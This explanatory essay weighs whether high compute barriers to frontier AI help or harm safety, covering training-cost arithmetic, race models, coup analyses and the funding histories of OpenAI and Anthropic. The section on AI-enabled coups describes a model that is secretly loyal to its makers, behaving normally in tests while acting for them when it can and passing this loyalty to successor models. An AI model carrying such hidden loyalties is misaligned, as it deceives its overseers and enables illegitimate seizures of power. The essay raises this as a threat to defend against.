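# Whether high compute barriers to frontier AI help or harm safety

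## What the compute barrier is and why it matters for safety

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability yet reached, takes so much compute that only a few organisations can do it. The compute barrier is the cost and scarcity of compute that keep others out. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether this barrier makes AI safer. Some think it does, because governments can monitor a dangerous technology more easily when few organisations develop it. Others worry about the power those organisations accumulate and their dependence on investors and cloud companies.

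People disagree partly because "safety" covers several dangers: a model could escape its developer's control, a criminal could use one to design a weapon, or a company or government could use AI to gain power that no one can challenge. A high compute barrier could plausibly reduce one of these dangers while increasing another.

### Training compute

A language model contains a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next word or word fragment (a "token") with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. It repeats this trillions of times. Researchers measure the work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction.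 A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 FLOP.

Developers pay for so much compute because a model's score on its training task improves predictably as training compute grows. Researchers have found these "scaling laws" in many areas of AI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues report in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that the compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling about every six months. According to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train, and GPT-4, two generations later, took about 2 × 10^25, or ten thousand times as much.

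Ordinary processors are too slow for training at this scale. Developers use graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which carry out thousands of multiplications at once, and connect many thousands of them in a single cluster. The connections matter as much as the chips, because each chip handles only part of the model or the data and has to exchange results with others at every step. A slow link leaves expensive hardware idle. The same number of chips scattered across the world would be much harder to use for one training run.

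### What 10^26 FLOP costs

Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, makes a convenient yardstick because rental prices for it are public. Its peak speed is about 989 teraFLOP per second (989 trillion operations) in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation the sum is:

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 70 million chip-hours

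A single H100 would need about 8,000 years. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 of them.

In November 2026 the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, in *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), put the rent of an H100 at about $3.11 an hour, citing Silicon Data's index. At that rate the run costs about $218 million. In mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those rates the same run costs $192 million and $248 million, respectively. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* also describes buyers who unknowingly pay very different rates for identical capacity.

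The price can also rise. The Silicon Data figure was up nearly 60% in a year, though still below its level when the index began in September 2024. One explanation reported by 星島日報 is that lenders had become less willing to accept chips as collateral, so firms that would have bought chips had to rent them.

Many large companies and most governments could raise about $200 million, but that sum leaves out the experiments and failed runs that come before a successful one, the salaries of skilled staff, the data, and the computing needed to run the finished model for its users. A developer would also have to find 29,000 chips, linked by a fast network, that are available to rent. These can be scarce, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster to buying drugs. Such shortages come and go, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental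 Rates* describes a sudden glut of supply.

Frontier developers and their suppliers commit far larger sums. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure "costs about $50 billion". The 29,000 chips in the example draw about 20 megawatts, and perhaps twice that with servers and cooling, so a one-gigawatt site could power about two dozen such clusters. Cape Fear Advisors also found that customers who sign for five years or more pay between a quarter and just under half of the short-term price. Newcomers usually can't credibly promise to pay rent that far ahead, so access to credit is a large part of the barrier.

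### Who is at the frontier

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). A looser definition of the frontier would include Meta and SpaceX's AI arm, formerly xAI, which also train very large models. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot and trail the leaders by some months.

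### Three sources of the barrier

The worked example measures the barrier that comes from market cost. Nobody designed this barrier, and it selects developers by wealth, so it excludes a careful university laboratory but admits a reckless billionaire.

Export controls restrict access to compute by country, so they limit even companies that can afford the chips. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, to hold back Chinese AI development. In late November 2026, as Washington tightened the controls, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The same outlet expected the limits to delay new models from two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.AI. Some chips still get past the controls. EconoTimes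 also reported on filings in China that tied a Shanghai site to a rack of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips.

Rules that restrict training would, at least in principle, select developers by their conduct, but such rules are mostly still proposals. Laws that apply above a set amount of training compute, called a compute threshold, have so far mainly required disclosure and testing. Belfield describes how they might become stricter. Developers would first notify the government of a planned frontier training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for a regulator's approval, much as rocket launch operators do. A company that refused oversight would not be allowed to amass the chips needed for such a run.

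These differences limit what any one piece of evidence can prove. If a rich newcomer turns out to be careless, that is evidence against relying on market cost, but we learn little from it about a licensing rule that would have turned the newcomer away. If a Chinese company does well with few chips, we learn something about export controls and much less about what a start-up in California can afford.

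### Why compute is easier to govern than other inputs

A model needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy easily, and people can move. Compute is physical, and Heim and colleagues name four properties that make it a practical tool for governments to regulate AI.

- It is detectable. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in one place and a great deal of electricity, which is hard to hide.
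- It is excludable. A supplier can withhold a chip from a particular buyer, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, look up their speed and the bandwidth between them, and estimate how much training they could support.
- It comes from few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines that TSMC uses to do so.

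Belfield compares the AI supply chain, where many steps have between one and three manufacturers, with nuclear technology, where each good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59.

A government can use these properties to see who is training what, for instance by having cloud companies check who their large customers are. It can also steer compute towards some users, such as academics, and away from others. The most ambitious use is enforcement. Heim and colleagues describe two mechanisms that did not exist when they wrote: chips that could connect at high speed to only a limited number of others, and a "start switch" that several parties would have to activate together to begin a risky training run.

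Regulating AI through compute works only for models that need a lot of it. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP to train. By the arithmetic above, 10^23 FLOP is about 70,000 chip-hours, or about $220,000 at November 2026 prices. A dangerous specialised model trained with that much compute would fall below any threshold meant for frontier models, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many harmless models.

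### The two arguments

One argument that the barrier helps safety is that it keeps the number of frontier developers small. Belfield estimated in 2024 that international governance of frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. A regulator can get to know that many firms, test their models and notice when one of them starts a large training run. The cost of compliance falls on companies that can easily afford it and spares small developers. Having fewer developers also lowers the chance that one of them is malicious or careless, and means that any agreement to slow down needs fewer parties. It may also ease racing pressure, the incentive to cut safety work because a rival may get ahead. On this view, a government that wants to prevent a dangerous training run has the rare advantage of knowing roughly who could attempt one and what they would have to buy first.

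The opposing case starts with the power and incentives of those few companies. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) favours using compute as a policy tool, but concedes that large concentrations of it are a growing source of economic and political power, and that companies may try to capture their regulators. Critics of the barrier go further. They argue that a developer that must raise billions has to satisfy investors who want products and growth, whatever its founders intended. It also needs chips, which usually belong to another company. By early 2024 almost all start-ups working on advanced AI, including Mistral, which had presented itself as a European champion, had entered "compute partnerships" with large American technology companies. Outsiders who might check the developers' claims can't afford to train comparable models. A few well-funded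 rivals may also race each other harder than a larger group would, with more at stake if one of them wins.

### Four questions

The two sides often talk past each other because they have different parts of the problem in mind. Four questions keep those parts separate.

- How many frontier developers are there? A single developer has nobody to race and nobody to check it, two may race fiercely, and ten are harder to bring to an agreement. More of them need not mean steadily more or less danger.
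- Which ones get in? The barrier filters for whatever it takes to get past it, which may be wealth, nationality or a government's approval. Care about safety is not automatically on the list, and the effort of getting in may change a developer that started out careful.
- Does the barrier hold? Belfield writes that the case for governing through compute would weaken if scaling laws failed, if algorithms improved a great deal, or if developers learned to train across scattered sites. Training at any fixed level of capability does get cheaper. Heim and colleagues answer that the most capable models will probably still come from a few developers for as long as extra compute keeps paying off. How much comfort that gives depends on whether the danger lies in having the best model or in having one that is good enough to do harm.
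- Who controls access? Chipmakers, cloud companies, investors and governments can all cut a developer off or attach conditions, and their reasons may have nothing to do with safety. Sometimes the supplier is itself a competitor. SpaceX rents computing power to both Anthropic and Google, on contracts that Cape Fear Advisors lists as running on ninety days' notice after an initial period.

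## Race models and coup analyses: how the number of developers changes the risk

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of races between AI developers, and in most of them the danger grows with the number of developers. The models usually end when someone builds the AI. Researchers who ask what the winner might do next, even with an AI that works as intended, tend to worry about having too few developers.

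### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a simple race in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each can speed up by skimping on precautions. The model has five quantities.

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. Each team draws its capability at random, and every value between 0 and µ is equally likely.
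- µ (mu) is the highest possible capability. When µ is large, skill usually settles the race. When it is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is the enmity between teams. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

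A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. (They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, since nobody knew how hard the problem was.) All teams then choose the same s. If one team trims its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d ÷ µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains d × s × e ÷ µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of d, which costs it d ÷ n. The gain and the cost balance when

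s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1.

With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. A team that cut its safety from 0.40 to 0.39 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point. Winning is worth 0.4 to it, so it would gain 0.002. It would also lose 0.002, because it already has a one-in-five chance of winning, and a win would be worth 0.01 less. The team therefore has no reason to make the cut. If all five had started at 0.6, a team would have gained 0.003 and lost 0.002 from the same cut, so every team would have made it.

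With two teams, the same formula gives complete safety. The chance of disaster is 33% with three teams, 80% with ten and 90% with twenty. An extra team matters little in a crowded field, since the third team adds 33 percentage points of risk but the twenty-first adds only about half a point. An extra team also matters little when skill counts for much more than risk-taking. At µ = 10 and e = 1, teams would choose complete safety in any field of up to ten.

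Knowledge changes the result. A team that knows only its own capability will gamble if it is weak and take more care if it is strong. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team can afford only as much safety as its lead over the runner-up allows. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster at µ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
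|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity never increases the risk of disaster and often reduces it a lot. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it reduces the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

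### Changing the assumptions

Two of these assumptions are extreme: the smallest lead wins the whole race, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relax both for a race between two states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive. Information about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous, because two states may learn that they are far apart and relax, or learn that they are level and cut corners. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads are very decisive, so openness about capabilities makes most races safer. This matters for compute governance because a monitoring scheme that counts chips could also show developers how far ahead their rivals are.

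The race is more dangerous in models where a losing developer can also cause a disaster. Weaker competitors take more risks, and every developer is tempted to rely on the others' safety work. This assumption seems closer to the current industry, in which several companies run similar models, and it strengthens the case for having few developers.

People seem to take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. We can't infer from a laboratory game how a company's board would behave with billions of dollars at stake, but the American labs' response to DeepSeek in January 2025 is a real case to compare with it.

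Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the choice of speed more directly. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Safety research continues in the background, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prospects of all of them, but each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. Finishing early also improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of catastrophe risk, by at least

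N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. A rule binding all the labs to one speed would remove the contest and count the whole danger, which would lower the hurdle to 0.25%.

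In this model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The fifth lab adds no risk because four labs already put all the compute they can into capability research. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The comparisons between cases are more informative. Going from three labs to two cuts the risk from 75% to 53%, while a common speed rule for all three cuts it to 6%. A single lab would face the same 0.25% hurdle, so it would go just as slowly without a rule. If two or more labs remain, much of the benefit of having few labs may be that they can agree on a common rule more easily.

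Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability findings immediately, since no lab could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely, and their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model doesn't account for. The result is still evidence against the assumption that a closed field is always slower.

A barrier can also limit each insider's compute, which may do harm. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed. Past a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. A firm that dropped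 out would still suffer from a rival's disaster, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because firms can pay for more safety work as well as more speed, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Expensive compute limits competition by keeping newcomers out, but it leaves the remaining firms with less to spend on safety.

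In some models, firms can restrain themselves without a government. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can agree to nothing more than a pacing strategy: the leader races a chosen distance beyond what current safety knowledge can handle, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Gan notes that firms find such pacing harder to sustain when they can hide their capabilities. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a firm may also hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments, and that premature releases become more likely as the firms' technologies become more similar.

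### One bad decision is enough

More developers can mean more danger even if none of them is racing. Suppose several well-meaning developers must each decide whether to release a model that would do more harm than good. Each estimates the balance separately, and their estimates contain errors. The model is released if even one of them judges it beneficial, so the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that people in this position will act more often than is best, even when all of them care only about the common good. They propose a principle that discourages anyone from acting alone.

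Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of making a dangerous release, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98^n

which is about 10% for five developers and 64% for fifty.

Developers' mistakes may not be independent, because they use similar training methods and safety tests and read the same research. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of at least one dangerous release would be 2% regardless of the number of developers. If they all shared one judgement half the time and judged separately the other half, the chance would be about 6% for five developers and 33% for fifty.

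With fifty developers, the average number of dangerous releases is still one, however correlated their mistakes are. Correlation changes how those releases are spread. Independent mistakes create many chances of a single accident, while shared mistakes create a small chance that every developer fails together, leaving no careful developer to help contain the damage.

Racing pressure could also push the 2% up as the field grows, and good regulation could bring it down. Fifty developers with a 0.2% chance each are about as safe as five with a 2% chance each, so a rule that kept out careless developers, or made them careful, could achieve as much as a barrier that cut the number of developers by nine-tenths. The calculation also treats every dangerous release as equally bad, although a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, while nobody can recall one that people have already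 downloaded.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to Bostrom and colleagues, defends people who act without waiting for general consent. One example would be an engineer who publishes a safety flaw that everyone else would rather keep quiet. The reverse of the curse is also a problem. If any single developer or official can block a release, the most pessimistic one decides, and useful models go unreleased.

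### What a small group could do with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue against having only a few AI developers in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies, by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They describe three ways this could happen.

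A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. This could begin as an ordinary effort to save money or move faster than an enemy. Once the systems ran enough of the army or the civil service, the leader could use them to ignore a court or cancel an election without anyone's consent.

The leaders of an AI company could also build a model that is secretly loyal to them. It would behave normally in tests and serve customers well, but act for the leaders when it had the chance. The danger grows when AI systems help build their successors, because a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to them. If a government later put such models in charge of weapons, the company's leaders would secretly control an army.

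Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design. This could happen if a company keeps its best model for internal use, if AI speeds up its own development and turns a small lead into a large one, or if a government merges all frontier work into a single project.

The compute barrier matters most for exclusive access. The cluster that trains a model can afterwards run a great many copies of it. At two FLOP per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 2 × 10^12 FLOP to generate each token. The 29,000 chips in the previous section's worked example, at the same 40% utilisation, could in theory produce nearly six million tokens a second. That is enough to run more than 500,000 copies at once, each generating ten tokens a second, which is faster than anyone types. Chips usually run less efficiently when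 they generate text, but even a tenth of that number would give whoever runs the cluster control of a workforce of more than 50,000.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose ways to restore the missing checks. They say AI companies should write rules against helping with a coup and apply them to their own executives as well as their customers. Companies should also protect training from tampering, record how staff use the most capable models, and let outsiders search those models for secret loyalties. Several groups should have access to frontier systems, so that no small group has exclusive access. The three also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

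Like the race models, this argument is about mechanisms. Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, so there is no record from which to estimate the odds. The argument assumes that AI can replace human cooperation in physical work as well as desk work, and that a lead would last long enough for someone to use it. The leading developers are a few months ahead of the best open-weight models, which might be too short for a plot to succeed, or long enough if AI research accelerates sharply in that time.

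Having more developers also protects against some of these routes much better than others. A president who wants an obedient bureaucracy could buy it from any of ten companies, so the number of developers hardly matters for this route. Secret loyalties are easier to survive when no single supplier's models run everything, though each new developer is another organisation that might plant them. Going from one frontier developer to three or four probably brings most of the protection against exclusive access, provided they are comparable and independent. A fiftieth developer would add little more of this protection but would increase the chance of a dangerous release.

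The disagreement is therefore greatest over merging the leading developers into a single project, which looks attractive in the race models and alarming in the coup analysis. Several of the remedies reduce this conflict because they spread access and oversight without adding developers. For example, three companies could train the frontier models while courts, legislatures, auditors and rival agencies used them. But a company or government that controls the computers can cut off the others' access.

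In *Computational Power and AI* (2023), Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that start-ups and universities depend on the few firms in the compute supply chain and end up building what those firms make possible. They favour antitrust measures to stop a company from using its hold on one layer of the industry to control the next. Most of their evidence concerns market power, which becomes a safety problem only under further conditions, such as a supplier pushing a dependent lab to release early or lobbying against rules that would slow its best customers. Regulators and outside experts will also find it harder to check these suppliers if they rely on the same companies for computing power.

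### Preparing for spread

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that governments and rich companies can easily afford the training. As costs fall, they argue, a government would need increasingly harsh measures to stop everyone else from obtaining such models.

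They also think restriction makes society more fragile. When thousands of products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit all of them, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. A policy of keeping models scarce can fail all at once if someone steals one. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees can study them closely enough for certain kinds of safety research.

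Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, a society's capacity to prevent harm from a shock and to limit and recover from any harm that occurs. Most of the defences they recommend work regardless of who made the AI. Fraud can't be detected from a request for a persuasive email, since a marketer might make the same request, but an email filter can catch the fraudulent email when it arrives. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. Software developers can use AI to find and fix flaws in their code before attackers exploit them.

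Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, estimates that restriction keeps dangerous capabilities from the public for a few months at most. A government that relied on restriction alone would be exposed if someone found a much cheaper way to train models. They say resilience gets less attention because a president can restrict a few companies with an order, while protecting hospitals, schools and power grids takes money, legislation and cooperation between agencies over many years.

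Software companies could use even a few months' delay to repair the flaws a new model had found, so a temporary barrier may work well alongside a programme of resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run. Their argument is weakest where defence is slow or expensive. A software company can release a fix in days, but a small hospital may take years to replace an old system, and no filter can undo the release of a new virus.

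It also rests on their view of AI. They expect people to remain in control of important decisions, and they call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its makers' intentions on a disastrous scale, a speculative risk. If they are wrong, more capable models in more hands would mean more chances to lose control. They concede that limiting access might help to contain a superintelligence, and that open models and more competition could make one harder to control. For now they advise governments to promote competition and open releases cautiously, and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

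## OpenAI and Anthropic: mission-driven labs that needed commercial capital

Developers are usually interchangeable in race models, but the compute barrier also affects what kind of organisation reaches the frontier. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to make AI safe and beneficial. Both labs later took money from large companies that expect a return, and their leaders attributed this to the cost of staying at the frontier.

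### A non-profit to rival Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online collection of the founders' correspondence, includes the message. Altman wanted a non-profit to own the technology. He also wanted researchers' pay not to depend on what they built, which he thought would reduce the conflict of interest. The bylaws he planned would require the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity.

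OpenAI opened that December. A draft of its announcement described a non-profit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". Musk thought a $100 million budget would look hopeless beside Google's and Facebook's, so he suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't give.

OpenAI's first big expense was salaries. Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI, and the day after the launch OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Compute seemed less urgent. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's lead scientist, wrote that massive clusters were "very worth getting" but mattered less than ideas, which came from top people.

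### Why the plan changed

Sutskever sounded very different sixteen months later. In updates from June and July 2017, which OpenAI (2024) published while fighting a lawsuit from Musk, he described the compute barrier as it was forming. Previously, a large cluster let a company run many experiments at the same time, but it couldn't run one large experiment any faster, so a university laboratory could still compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to link hundreds of chips, and a single experiment could now be a hundred times bigger without taking longer. Sutskever estimated that a competitive cluster had to be 10 to 100 times larger than before.

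OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he estimated that Google's Brain team had about 100,000. He asked for 5,000, at a cost of up to $18 million over the next year, and expected spending to grow exponentially after that. He still thought less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI.

The founders agreed that a for-profit company could raise such sums, but they couldn't agree on who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and hold most of the equity, and he outlined a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, objected that one person could end up with absolute control of AGI. They also admitted that they hadn't objected sooner because, even before OpenAI had any investors, they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions.

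Musk cut off his funding and later proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, which could have given it $1 billion at once. Brockman replied in January 2018 that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit". He had found some appetite for donations among the people he approached, and a "very large appetite" for investments. That December, Altman wrote that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Musk answered that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

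### The profit cap and its removal

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a compromise, a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. Investors and employees could own stakes in it, but their returns were capped. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. If an early investor's $10 million stake would otherwise have earned $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the other $4 billion would go to the non-profit.

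The cap on investors' returns mattered only if AGI produced enormous wealth. Below the cap, investors gained from every extra dollar of profit, as in any other company, so the cap did little to reduce the pressure to launch products. OpenAI relied on the non-profit's board to limit that pressure.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. By 2023 it had invested $13 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft also became OpenAI's main source of compute.

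In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the cap. The commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. Investors received ordinary shares with no limit on returns, so the investor in the example would keep all $5 billion. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. It received about 26% of the shares, compared with Microsoft's 27%, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. In effect, these replaced its claim on everything above the cap.

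SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, had given OpenAI a strong reason to restructure, because it could invest much less if OpenAI didn't do so by the end of the year. The new structure also attracted other investors. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

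Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission and profiting from it, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted both men removed, the for-profit company dismantled, and up to $150 billion returned to the foundation. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit company himself and now wanted to hurt a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a duty to the public. Musk's lawyers promised to appeal.

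### Anthropic's route to the stock market

Dario Amodei, a former head of research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues. In its 2021 certificate, the company promised to develop AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" (Willison, 2026). Later versions refer instead to humanity's long-term benefit.

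*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains why someone worried about AI would build it. Amodei thinks the size of the danger depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models. A company that did this well could improve conduct across the industry, if it was close enough to the frontier for rivals to take notice.

That plan needed frontier compute, and companies that sold compute supplied much of the money. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts Amazon's investment at $8 billion, with up to $25 billion more to follow, and Anthropic's agreed spending with Amazon's cloud business at over $100 billion. That commitment is at least three times the $33 billion Amazon might invest in total. Google has also invested in Anthropic and supplied it with compute since 2023.

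In a July 2025 memo that WIRED obtained, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He didn't like enriching dictators, but wrote that it would be hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should benefit from its success. The region had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He also acknowledged that the hope of further investment could give the funders some soft power over the company. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion round that September. The cost of staying at the frontier clearly changed what Anthropic was willing to do, although the decision was about whose money to take rather than how to test or release a model.

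Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to net about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. Google bought about $10 billion of stock. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it credit to help pay for that equipment, bought about $1 billion.

The prospectus shows how much it costs to compete at the frontier. Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). About $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or cancellable, and some payments run to 2045 (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026). The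 remaining commitments, about $682 billion, equal ten years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

Revenue in that quarter was $17 billion, twelve times the figure of a year earlier, yet Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It mainly blamed $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones. A discount of about 11% on that compute would have eliminated the loss, as would excluding a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity, which Anthropic also cited. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that expensive short-term rentals may be one reason for the huge long-term commitments.

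### Was compute the real reason?

Musk and his co-founders agreed in 2018 that OpenAI needed billions of dollars, though they disagreed about almost everything else, and its later spending proved them right. According to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. Close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. That was more than Sutskever had once expected the hardware for AGI to cost in total, though part of it paid for serving customers rather than for training.

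OpenAI's founders wanted a for-profit company to attract researchers as well as to pay for compute. Google and Facebook were offering some researchers packages worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and a charity couldn't offer a stake that might make its staff rich. The stakes OpenAI eventually gave its employees undid Altman's original plan to separate researchers' wealth from what they built.

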